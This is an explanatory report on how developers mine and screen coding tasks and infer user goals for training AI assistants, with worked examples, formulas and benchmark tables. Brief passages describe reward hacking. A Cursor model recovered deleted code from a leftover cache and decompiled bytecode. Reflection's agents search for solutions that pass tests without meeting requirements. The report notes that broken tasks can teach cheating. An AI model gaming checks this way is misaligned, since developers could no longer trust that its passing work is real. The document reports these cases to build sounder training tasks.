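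The Chinese online retailer JD.com treats the process as a conversion funnel, counting the tasks lost at each stage so that its engineers can see which stage to improve. Its report, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), does not include the counts. The first stage accepts projects in twelve programming languages if they have more than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks or likes) and at least two merged pull requests. These low thresholds mainly exclude abandoned experiments and personal projects. The company then selects changes by how clear their descriptions are and how many files they modify.

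Next, AI agents try to build an environment for each project. When they fail, a person steps in, and JD.com adds working solutions to a library for the agents to use later. A quick trial run checks that the basics work. Other agents find the relevant tests and run them before and after the change, and the company removes environments whose tests cover too little of the code. The tasks include fixing bugs, improving features, writing tests, and refactoring, which means reorganising code without altering what it does. Refactoring fits the original recipe badly, because a successful refactoring often changes no test results.

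### Screening for clarity and difficulty

A task can pass all these checks and still be unfair, either because its tests check for something the request doesn't mention or because they are so weak that a wrong solution passes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the most elaborate screening of any of these systems. Reflection, which develops models and releases their weights, combined tasks it mined itself, tasks it bought from vendors, and tasks from seven open collections.

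After confirming that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the new, Reflection has language models examine each task. In the first round, the models look for requests that leak the solution or depend on a discussion the assistant can't see, tests that accept only one of several correct solutions, and commands that report success regardless of the result. A model rewrites requests that can be repaired, and Reflection discards tasks that can't be fixed.

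In a second round, a model that has not seen the gold patch judges whether the assistant could work out every tested requirement, whether the tests enforce what the request asks for, and whether they would reject a trivial or incomplete solution. The model answers each of these three questions three times, and a single valid "no" rejects the task. This will also remove many good tasks. If each answer had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good task, and the nine answers were independent, only 63% of good tasks would survive. In practice the answers are probably correlated, so the loss would be smaller.

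Finally, AI agents look for flaws in the task in two ways. One agent looks for a reasonable solution that the tests reject. For the bank-statement task, it might find that the tests require an ordinary minus sign in the output, although nothing in the request or the project rules out a typographic one. Another agent lists the requirements before looking at the hidden tests, then tries to write a solution that passes them without meeting every requirement. Such a solution might convert only the amount 250.00.

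Difficulty depends on the model being trained. Poolside has its model attempt each task beforehand and drops those that it always or never solves. To see why, consider how the company's RL algorithm works. The model makes several attempts at a task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others, weighted by length:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ,

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and bᵢ is the average for the rest. Attempts with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A become less likely. If eight attempts of equal length all succeed, each has A = 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing. The same is true if they all fail. If two succeed, each success has A = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and each failure has A = 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29.

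Poolside then samples the remaining tasks in proportion to the share of attempts that failed. A task the model solves a quarter of the time comes up three times as often as one it solves three quarters of the time. This is efficient, but how often a goal appears in training then depends on the model's weaknesses as well as on how the developer collected the goals.

Reflection likewise removes coding tasks that a reference model reliably solves. For tasks that involve typing commands at a terminal, it also removes any that a strong model fails to solve in a set number of attempts. The company acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task is impossible. But very hard tasks are difficult to tell apart from broken ones, and broken tasks may teach a model to cheat, since cheating is the only way to get a reward from them.

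### Writing a request when there is no issue

Many useful code changes are made without anyone filing an issue. A programmer notices a problem, fixes it and writes a few words about the fix. When there is an issue, the pull request may cite only its number, so Zhu and colleagues add the text of linked issues to each pull request in their collection.

Poolside takes its requests directly from commits, so they are in the words of someone who worked on the software. But developers write commit messages to tell colleagues what they did, so some work poorly as instructions. An assistant could act on "Read amounts in brackets", but it would learn much less about what to do from "Fix crash in statement import" and almost nothing from "address review comments".

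A language model can write the request instead. SWE-Next can give a model a summary of the change and evidence from the failing tests, and have it write a problem statement. Reflection reconstructs requests from commit descriptions and code changes for a stage of training before RL. For the bank-statement change, a model might write that the library should return a negative number for any amount in brackets, including amounts with a currency symbol. That is clearer than the original issue and matches the tests better. But the model has seen the solution, so, as with the leaky intent statements for chats, it can include requirements that the original user thought of only later or never.

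Liang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that assistants trained on model-written issues can perform about as well as those trained on real ones. This evidence doesn't show that the model-written issues resemble what people would have typed.

A developer can also make model-written requests vague on purpose. Reflection does this for its terminal tasks, with a setting that controls how much each request spells out. Its report shows two versions of a request to combine two branches (parallel copies) of a project. The short one asks the assistant to merge both branches, keep the changes from each, and make sure the tests pass. The long one also forbids deleting files unnecessarily, rewriting the project's history and installing extra packages. A careful programmer would probably follow most of those rules without being told. With the short version, the assistant has to infer them, though the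 omissions reflect what the developer thinks users leave out.

### Making tasks by breaking working code

Good models eventually run out of mined tasks that challenge them. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in assistant. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that its coding model learned to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the company selected and created harder tasks as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version.

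One of its methods is feature deletion. An agent receives a working project with many tests and removes the code for one feature while keeping everything else working. The assistant's task is to rebuild the feature, and the tests for it provide the reward. In the bank-statement library, the agent might remove support for foreign currencies. The assistant would have to restore it without breaking the parts that read dates and amounts.

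Reflection removes a feature's code and tests, then uses hidden tests designed to accept different ways of building the feature. The hidden tests must fail when the feature is missing and pass when the original code is restored. The project's remaining tests must pass without the feature. Each task must also pass three separate trials of its environment. Reflection uses this method to get tasks that are larger than most mined changes and often span several files.

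Deleting a feature can leave traces of its code. Cursor found that its model had recovered a deleted function's signature, meaning its name and inputs, from a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code. It also decompiled Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs run, to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out on its own. Reflection therefore searches for surviving copies of the deleted code and has agents try to exploit anything left behind.

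Another approach, used by SWE-smith, is to inject a bug. A program or language model alters working code, for instance by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and keeps the change if existing tests then fail. The original code serves as the gold patch. Both JD.com and Reflection draw on the SWE-smith collection. One environment can be reused for many bugs. SWE-smith has 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, or about 390 per project, whereas SWE-Next averages seven for each project that yielded any.

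The drawback is that nobody wanted these repairs. The deleted features were once worth building, but the developer's software determines which ones disappear and how often, and injected bugs may not resemble the mistakes people make. Liang and colleagues argue that skills learned from such tasks may transfer less well to real issues, but their results support this only weakly. The same small model solved 17.4% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on successful solutions from SWE-Next and 15.2% after fine-tuning on those from SWE-smith, but the SWE-Next set was almost twice as large and used a different agent system.

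SWE-Next also reports a fairer comparison with R2E-Gym, another collection it classes as synthetic. Each set had 400 solutions produced by the same model. SWE-Next led by 8.2% to 7.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of two tasks out of 500. On a second benchmark of 300 tasks, it led by five. If real changes are better training material for this kind of test, the advantage seems to be small.

### Comparing the yields

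The table sets these systems side by side. A dash means that the developer has not reported the detail.

| System | Source | Author of the request | Verifier | Main filters | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Pull requests from 12 Python projects | People who wrote issues | Tests in the files the change edited | Merged; names an issue; edits tests; at least one fail-to-pass test | 2,294 of 93,139 (2.5%) |
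| SWE-Next | Merged pull requests from 3,971 Python projects | Language model | Tests run before and after the merge | Small change; some test improves and none gets worse | 2,308 of 102,582 (2.2%) |
| Laguna | Commits in public repositories | Author of the commit | The project's tests | Gold patch passes and empty patch fails; popularity; code quality; difficulty | 30,000–60,000 of about 236,000 (13–25%) |
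| JoyAI-LLM Flash | Issues, pull requests and commits in 12 languages; SWE-smith | – | Tests run before and after the change | More than 10 stars; two merged pull requests; clear description; test coverage | – |
| Beam | Mined changes, vendors, open collections, deleted features | Varies; a model repairs some | Tests, plus a model that looks for cheating | Clear request; adequate tests; not reliably solved already | Nearly 1 million of several million, across all subjects |
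| Composer 2.5 (deleted features) | Working projects | – | Tests for the deleted feature | Harder tasks chosen during training | – |
| SWE-smith | Bugs injected into 128 Python projects | Language model | Tests that the bug broke | Bug must break a test | 50,000 tasks |

The percentages are not directly comparable because their denominators differ. SWE-bench's 2.5% is a share of all the pull requests the researchers collected, including ones that were never merged. SWE-Next's 2.2% is a share of the changes it ran, after it had rejected large changes and those that only affected documentation. Measured the same way, SWE-bench kept 20% of the candidates that reached testing (2,294 of 11,407). These candidates all had edited tests and a linked issue, and they came from twelve well-maintained projects whose environments people had set up by hand.

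Poolside doesn't explain how it assembled its 236,000 commits. If it had already removed those without tests, that would help explain its higher yield. Beam's figure covers mathematics, science, web search and other subjects as well as software, so the coding tasks that survived could make up anywhere from a small fraction of the total to most of it.

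## Can a goal be recovered from the traces a person leaves?

A developer who mines goals infers what a person wanted from a message or a code change. Several goals could usually have led to the same message or change, so the inferred goal is a hypothesis. Training then rewards the assistant as if that goal were correct.

### Several goals behind one message

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, write the inference out using Bayes' rule. If u is what the user says and g is a possible goal, then

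P(g | u) = P(u | g) P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) P(g′),

where the sum runs over every goal under consideration. P(g) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(u | g) is how likely a person with that goal would be to say u. To estimate P(u | g), the researchers have a language model role-play a person with the goal and look at how probable it finds the user's words. In their example, the user might want cocoa or noodles. "I'd like something sweet" is much more likely to come from someone who wants cocoa, so the probability of cocoa goes up.

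But suppose the user says "I'd like something warm", and people who want cocoa and people who want noodles are equally likely to say that. The likelihoods cancel, so a model that gave cocoa a 70% probability before still gives it 70%, and its answer comes entirely from its starting assumption. Another thousand people saying the same thing wouldn't help, because the log would look identical whether all of them wanted cocoa or half of them wanted noodles. A model that records the likeliest goal for each conversation would record cocoa every time, leaving nobody in the goal set who wants noodles.

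Ma and colleagues keep a list of possible goals with a probability for each. The list includes an "Unspecified" goal, for which the model simulates a person with no particular aim. If this goal explains the user's words best, the software treats this as evidence that the real goal is missing from the list and proposes new ones. The conversation pipelines described earlier keep only one account of what each user wanted, so they don't preserve how uncertain that account was.

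This is an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour can't identify the reward. An agent that gets the same reward whatever it does could behave in any way. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The third reason, which is the one that matters for goal mining, is that two quite different rewards can both make the observed behaviour the best choice. The contributor who made the bank-statement library parse (250.00) may have wanted it to support accountants' notation, or just to stop it crashing on odd amounts. Either aim could have led to the same edit, but an assistant that made the library skip unreadable amounts with a warning would satisfy only the second.

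More data doesn't necessarily help, because several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). It helps to watch the same person in different situations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a single task can never identify a person's reward, but two rewards that lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task can differ only by a constant, which makes no practical difference.

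Longer records of one person should therefore give better guesses. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) infers people's motives from many of their interactions, and those people rated 75.9% of the insights as deep. That is encouraging, though an insight can feel deep without being true. The usual way of mining WildChat, however, produces a separate goal for each conversation without using the same person's other requests.

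### Asking people what they were thinking

The direct way to check an inferred goal is to ask the user. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,058 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each person picked two everyday tasks and had ten minutes to work on each with one of 20 language models. They could attach notes, hidden from the assistant, explaining why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. The dataset has 2,155 conversations with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes.

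GPT-5.4 sorted the reasons for sending a message into seven kinds:

| Reason | What the user was doing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task motivation and goal | Introducing a task and why they needed it | 36.9% |
| Task continuation | Following up on the same task | 21.4% |
| Context and constraints | Giving circumstances, preferences or limits | 13.1% |
| Content expectation | Saying what the answer should contain | 11.5% |
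| Style expectation | Saying how the answer should look or sound | 5.0% |
| Task reorientation | Changing the objective | 12.1%, with the next row |
| Social and other | Greeting, thanking, or commenting on the chat | – |

It sorted the reactions into five:

| Reaction | What the user thought | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit affirmation | The reply met their expectations | 72.2% |
| Content relevance | Something was missing or irrelevant | 11.9% |
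| Presentation style | The tone, wording or structure was wrong | 6.4% |
| Scope fit | The length, detail or breadth was wrong | 6.1% |
| Partial satisfaction | The reply was good but needed a small change | 3.4% |

Jin and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could infer these thoughts from the text. The models received the conversation up to and including the message in question when guessing a reason, and usually the user's next message as well when guessing a reaction. A different model compared each guess with the user's note on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a vague connection and 3 means that the guess captures part of the thought but not its core. The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. No model averaged above 3.02 on either.

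In one failure, a learner asked how to start a motorcycle and what the switches do, then typed "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 guessed that the learner wanted to know whether the licence test covers the switches. The learner's note was about legal trouble, avoiding arrest, and the safety of learning alone, which the researchers interpret as asking whether a licence was needed at all. A goal set built from the guess would include preparing for a licence test instead.

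Some low scores matter less for training, because the scores measure how well a model recovers a person's thought, and a model could miss the thought but still get the task right. A student struggling to manage their time mentioned, partway through the conversation, that people at home kept interrupting them to ask for favours. Claude guessed that the student wanted advice on handling the interruptions. This scored 1, because the student's note said that they felt close to a solution and had remembered another big problem, which they shared so that the plan would suit them better. An assistant trained on Claude's guess would presumably still have helped this student well.

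The reactions are more worrying because Naous and colleagues reconstruct simulated users' opinions in much the same way, by having a model read ahead to the user's next message. One person asked for a quick meal before the gym, then said they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that the suggestion had partly disappointed them, but their note said "Wow" and praised the level of detail. Another asked for a three-day exercise plan and got 1,200 words that included nutrition advice, supplements and success tips. They privately complained that they had asked only for the plan, but Gemini concluded that they were satisfied because their next message requested a five-day diet.

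People often keep their complaints to themselves. In the same set of conversations, the researchers found 1,000 usable cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes but only 450 in the messages that followed. People also keep quiet when they are happy. In the notes, 72% of the reactions were approving, whereas only 1% of the states that Naous and colleagues reconstructed from WildChat were praise. Part of that gap must come from asking for reactions, since someone who has to write something will often write "good answer".

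The notes aren't a perfect record of what people wanted either. Jin and colleagues describe them as thoughts as reported, because people who know they will have to explain themselves may form tidier intentions than usual. Participants could also write notes after the fact, and most notes are short. A human reader might not match them much better than the models did. Still, when the models were given the more informative notes, their score for predicting the user's next message rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. So the notes seem to contain something that the conversation doesn't, although some of the gain could come from notes that people wrote after sending that next message.

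A plausible reason is easy to mistake for the right one. *PersonaFactor* (2026), which uses the same data to test a method for personalising assistants, tells its judging model not to reward reasons that are merely plausible. Goal extraction for training usually has no such check, because there is no note to compare the extracted goal with.

Broad categories are easier to recover than specific reasons. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a small model sorted users' messages into types of intent and matched expert labels 87.9% of the time. When it had to predict the type before seeing the message, it still matched 71.4% of the time. But the experts read the same text as the model, so they could agree with it and both be wrong about what the user intended.

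### What the tests ask for

For code, the hidden tests serve as the goal, and engineers can check whether they match the request. OpenAI has done this several times. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench. They flagged 38.3% for requests that left out too much and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The review eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. The standard was deliberately strict, since three people reviewed each task and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the remaining tasks.

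One of the rejected tasks came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that the library ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required a warning, worded exactly as in the original fix, that the setting was unused and would be removed in a later version. The people working on the fix had agreed on that message in the pull request's discussion, which the assistant can't see. The user might have been just as happy if the setting had started working.

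OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that had passed the first. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the request doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
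| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material flaw | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks with unfair tests are much more likely to end up in that group, so it is not a random sample. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which would be the overall rate if all the others were sound. The true rate could be higher, because choosing tasks that a model fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict but misses tests so weak that a wrong solution passes.

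The example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of how it is organised. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds, such as a string. The contributor who fixed this wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the new test file loads that function by name. If an assistant solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the test file can't load and none of its tests run. SWE-bench's check for missing names was meant to catch cases like this, and three reviewers had looked at the task in 2024 without raising a serious objection.

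The wide test comes from sympy, a library for doing algebra in Python. Its function nthroot_mod looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, then x = 0 is a solution, and the user reported that the function missed it. For a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, for example, it should return 0. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues and extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the rest.

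Both cases mix up what different people wanted. The pylint user wanted better diagrams, and the contributor chose the function's name. In sympy, people wanted all three repairs, so the tests are a reasonable record of what the contributor set out to do, but a poor one of what the person who wrote this particular issue asked for. A merged pull request shows that somebody made a change and the project accepted it, but it is weaker evidence of what the person who complained wanted.

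OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, gives a better idea of how common such problems are because it screened every public task in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 longer tasks also taken from repositories. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer inspection. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers also found that 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark had tests that an incomplete solution could pass, more than twice the agents' figure. OpenAI puts the overall share of broken tasks at about 30% and notes that people wrote these issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long discussions. Training sets made the same way probably have similar flaws unless the developer screens them as carefully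 as Reflection does.

### Goals that take shape along the way

In the cases so far, the user had a definite goal, even if it was poorly recorded. But people often start with only a rough idea of what they want. In the ThoughtTrace conversations, 57% of users' messages extended or built on the previous request. Presumably some of these users knew from the start what they wanted and others worked it out from the replies.

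*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains assistants for users who are still working out what they want. Its simulated user has a tree of intents that runs from general to specific. For example, someone who asks for a poem about an animal might turn out to want the animal to be a pet, then a cat, and also want an indoor setting. At first the simulated user knows only some of the general intents, and an intent can become known only after the more general one above it. The user can't answer "What kind of animal?", but if the assistant writes about a cat or asks whether the animal should be a pet, the user recognises the idea and can talk about it from then on.

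Near misses count too. Each intent starts with a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related alternative the assistant offers is worth 0.25. Suppose the user would like a cat, the threshold is 0.6, and the assistant suggests a dog and a rabbit. The two suggestions add up to 0.5, which isn't enough, but they lower the threshold to 0.1. One more near miss in the next reply then moves the intent from "undiscovered" to "emerging", meaning the user can hint at it. Another round of near misses could make it fully known.

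If Iₜ is the set of intents the user knows at turn t, the reward for a reply of n tokens (words or pieces of words) is

R = (|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ|) − min(λ · max(0, n − τ), 1).

The first part counts newly discovered intents and the second penalises long replies. For most of training, τ was 250 and λ was 0.001, so a 750-token reply that revealed two intents would earn 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A short question that the user couldn't answer would earn 0.

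The researchers built the trees backwards from finished work: stories posted on Reddit, news articles, and drawings. A language model listed the requirements that each piece satisfied, made them gradually more general, and arranged them into trees, with about 27 intents per piece. This method faces the identification problem, because a finished story doesn't show which of its features the writer cared about. If a writer included a cat by accident, the tree still treats it as something the user wants. Crowdworkers checked a sample of the links between general and specific intents. In 86% of the pairs, both intents concerned the same aspect of the work, and in 85% of those, the second was usefully more specific. The trees therefore mostly make sense, but the crowdworkers couldn't know what the writers had wanted.

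In simulated creative-writing conversations, training the small model Qwen3-8B this way raised its discovery score from 39.0 with careful prompting to as much as 45.2. The score measures how many intents the model helped the user find. An assistant from earlier work that had learned to ask clarifying questions did no better than the model it was based on, partly because the simulated users can't answer open questions about things they haven't discovered. Real people sometimes can, so they are a better test.

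Kim and colleagues recruited 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants: the original Qwen3-8B, the same model prompted to help users explore, or the DiscoverLLM version. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the experience out of 10. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% gave a rating of 8 or more, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. These percentages fit groups of 25 people, which would make the lead over the original model one person. People who used DiscoverLLM also tended to finish sooner and to be satisfied earlier. Some wrote that it had anticipated what they were thinking, but others found its options overwhelming. The study suggests that the method doesn't put people off, but it is too small to show that they prefer it.

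The method assumes that users never change their minds about an intent once they have discovered it. The researchers checked this in the 75 conversations and found a real reversal in only four. In one, the user asked for free verse and then wanted it to rhyme. A language model chose which conversations the researchers checked by hand, so they may have missed a few, but reversals seem uncommon in short writing tasks.

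A more doubtful assumption is that users already had the intent before the conversation began. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead form their goals during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. In one simulated example, the assistant offers three directions for a story and the user realises that they want a cyberpunk setting. A real person might agree because it matched a vague idea they already had or because it was one of the three options, and the log would look the same either way. If people often form their goals like this, then goals mined from chats with ChatGPT are partly ChatGPT's suggestions, and an assistant trained on them will learn to predict that users want what an earlier assistant proposed.

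### When an imperfect goal is good enough

One reply is that a developer doesn't need the exact goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that if the aim is to find the best policy, it is enough to infer a reward that has the same best policies as the true one. If the tenant with the broken heating wanted to stay on good terms with the landlord, but the extracted goal was to avoid an argument about the rent, a friendly letter is right in both cases.

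Training can even work with a goal that nobody had. When a robot fails at a task it can't yet do, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels the attempt with what the robot did accomplish and trains on that, so that the progress carries over to the original task. For example, if a robot was supposed to put a cup on a shelf but left it on the table, the attempt is relabeled as a success at putting a cup on a table. *AgentHER* (2026) does something similar with failed attempts by language-model agents. It accepts a new goal only if the record supports every factual claim in it and two judging models are both confident that the agent achieved it.

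By the same reasoning, the misread motorcycle question could still be useful. Some learners want to know which controls the licence test covers, and an assistant that practises answering them gets better at explaining motorcycles. But it also learns that people who type "Is it a must for a riders licence" are asking about the test, which was wrong for the one person known to have typed it. Training on a wrong goal can improve the assistant's skill at a task without teaching it what people usually mean, because that depends on how often people who use those words have each goal.

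Mistakes in the verifier are also tolerable if they are random and not too common. Suppose it reverses each verdict with probability e. A correct solution then earns an average reward of 1 − e and a wrong one earns e, so correct solutions still earn more if e is below one half. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately added errors to the rewards of models learning to code. It detected no loss in peak performance at an error rate of 15%, though the experiment was too small to rule one out. At 25% and 30%, performance was significantly worse.

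The flaws in mined goals, however, are mostly systematic rather than random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that AI-generated supervision can introduce systematic bias. The pylint test always rejects solutions that don't use the contributor's function name, so the assistant can earn more reward only by guessing the name. If a judging model takes every follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, it will reward the 1,200-word exercise plan each time, and the assistant will learn to add nutrition advice that nobody asked for.

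## Which users and requests are missing?

Even if a developer inferred every goal correctly, the goal set could have the wrong mix, because the people and projects that leave usable records aren't typical of everyone who uses an assistant. A coverage gap is a kind of user or goal that exists in real use but is rare or absent in the goal set. To find one, a developer has to compare the goal set with a record of what people ask for. Researchers at JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, published such a comparison in October 2026.

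### What programmers ask for

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed about 14,000 messages that software engineers sent to the coding assistant in their JetBrains editor, across 4,782 conversations. Half of the conversations had a single user message, a third had three or more, and about a tenth had eight or more. First messages averaged 31 words and later ones 16 to 19, whereas requests in SWE-bench average 195 words.

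A language model gave each message one of 16 labels. Six are for work on the project's files: new feature, bug fix, refactoring, tests, documentation and transformation (such as converting code to another language). A seventh, "execute", is for running a command, a test or a deployment. Six more are for planning, code review, data analysis, explaining the project's own code, answering general programming questions, and debugging, which here means finding out why something fails without fixing it. The last three are for questions about the assistant itself, greetings, and "other".

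The labels are only roughly reliable. When three models labelled the same 100 conversations, pairs of models agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the team had no human labels to check against. Some labels also depend on convention. If a programmer pastes in only an error message, the labelling instructions count this as a bug fix, although the programmer may only want to know what the error means.

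The researchers applied the same labels to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 longer tasks mined from repositories. New features made up 54.7% of its tasks and bug fixes 39.1%, for a total of 93.8%. In the JetBrains data, the shares were 18.9% and 25.9%, for a total of 44.8%. In conversations with at least three user messages, 9.7% of messages asked a general programming question and 6.1% asked how the project's own code worked.

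Like the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, training sets mined from merged changes probably skew toward requests to change code, because each task is built from a code change. If a programmer asks how the login page works and gets a good answer, the repository has no record of it.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) also sampled 20,000 sessions from a coding agent's users in June and July 2026. The 14,603 sessions that involved code covered a much broader range of work than SWE-bench, which concentrates on debugging. When Anthropic sorted sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by the user's goal, 17% were about operating software, 14% about planning or exploring, and 13% about producing analysis or prose.

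However, no single mixture is correct. Slinko and colleagues also labelled 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections and looked at those with at least three user messages. SpecStory, a set of sessions exported from code editors, was the most similar to the JetBrains data but had more planning. The sessions in DataClaw, which users contribute themselves, were mostly short instructions to run things. In SWE-chat, described below, running things and planning were both very common. The researchers conclude that people who build a benchmark should name the users it is meant to represent and measure what those users do. The mixture also seems to vary between records of finished work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that fixes made up 41.6% of the pull requests written by GitHub Copilot, a larger share than for the other agents it compared.

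### What a wrong mixture can cost

There is a simple limit on how much the mixture can distort a measurement. Let V(g) be the average score, between 0 and 1, that a fixed assistant gets on goals of kind g. Its average score is J(p) = Σ p(g)V(g) among real users and J(q) = Σ q(g)V(g) on the goal set. Then

|J(p) − J(q)| ≤ ½ Σ |p(g) − q(g)|.

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between p and q. It is the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The inequality holds because every kind of goal scores between 0 and 1, so goals more common in p can raise the average by at most this distance, and goals more common in q can lower it by at most the same amount.

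In the earlier failing-test example, the distance was 0.17 (97% against 80%), and the average score of the assistant that always guessed "repair" fell by the same amount.

For SWE-Bench Pro and the JetBrains users, with three kinds of request, the figures are:

| Request | SWE-Bench Pro (q) | JetBrains (p) | Difference (p − q) | Weight (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% | −35.8 | 0.35 |
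| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% | −13.2 | 0.66 |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% | +49.0 | 8.9 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is 49 percentage points, so the distance is 0.49. In the worst case, an assistant that always succeeds at features and bug fixes and always fails at everything else would score 0.94 on the benchmark and 0.45 with JetBrains users. If it scored 0.7 on features and fixes and 0.4 on everything else, the averages would be 0.68 and 0.53. If it were equally good at all three, the two averages would be equal.

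The possible loss is larger when the developer also trains on q. The best possible assistant for q can score lower on p than the best possible assistant for p by up to twice the distance, because scores on q can be too high for one assistant and too low for the other. Here that would be 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theory guarantees almost nothing. The actual loss depends on how well skills carry over. A model that has learned to fix bugs in a project has probably also learned a good deal about explaining the project's code.

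The 0.49 is hard to interpret because the calculation assumes that the assistant does equally well on the same kind of task, such as bug fixes, from either source. The JetBrains users describe their bug fixes in a few dozen words, while SWE-Bench Pro gives the full details, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. Comparing individual goals instead of three broad kinds would give a distance of at least 0.49 and probably more.

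Second, SWE-Bench Pro's percentages are shares of tasks, while the JetBrains percentages are shares of messages. A programmer who asks in turn for a feature, a plan, an explanation of the existing code and a review has sent four messages but may have had one goal throughout. Features and fixes might have had a larger share if Slinko and colleagues had counted goals instead. Counting messages also gives long conversations more weight. The third of conversations with at least three user messages must contain roughly 70% of all the messages.

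A developer who knows both p and q could try to correct the mixture by giving each goal a weight of p/q, as in the last column of the table. This makes the average right but much less precise. About 45 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks fall under "everything else", and they would carry 55% of the total weight. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give an equally precise average. As a share of the original number it is

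1 / Σ (p(g)² / q(g)) = 1 / (0.07 + 0.17 + 4.91) ≈ 0.19.

So the 731 tasks would be equivalent to about 142 equally weighted tasks. In training, more than half of the episodes would come from the same 45 tasks, and the assistant might memorise them.

Weighting also can't create missing goals. If those 45 tasks are mostly refactoring, weighting them by 8.9 gives the assistant a lot of practice at refactoring. If q contains no planning tasks, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, so the developer has to find or make some first.

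### Adding the missing requests

Slinko and colleagues tried to generate some of the missing requests. Their method, SWE-TaskFlow, keeps the project, required change and tests from each SWE-Bench Pro task and alters only what the user says.

First, a language model splits the long request into three messages that reveal the requirements gradually. This left 700 usable tasks. Then the software inserts up to three questions about how the project's code works, which a model writes after reading a record of an agent solving the task. Each question needs a hidden reference answer that is true both before and after the change, and a script that produces evidence for that answer when run on a clean copy of the project. For the bank-statement library, the user might first ask how the library decides which column holds the date, then ask it to support amounts in brackets, and only later mention the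 pound sign.

To measure how closely the result resembles real conversations, the team compares three distributions: the number of messages in a conversation (L), the types of request (T), and the transitions from each type to the next (R). For each one, P is the JetBrains distribution, Q is the benchmark's, and M is the average of the two. The difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

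D = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

which is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The similarity is S = 1 − D, and the alignment score is

100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3).

The score is the product of the three similarities, so a 0 on any one of them makes the whole score 0. The original benchmark scores 0 because each of its tasks has only one user message, while the team's target is conversations with at least three. The table shows similarities multiplied by 100.

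| Version | Lengths | Request types | Transitions | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three messages | 49.1 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| Split, with questions at the end | 83.9 | 81.5 | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| Split, with questions at random positions | 83.9 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
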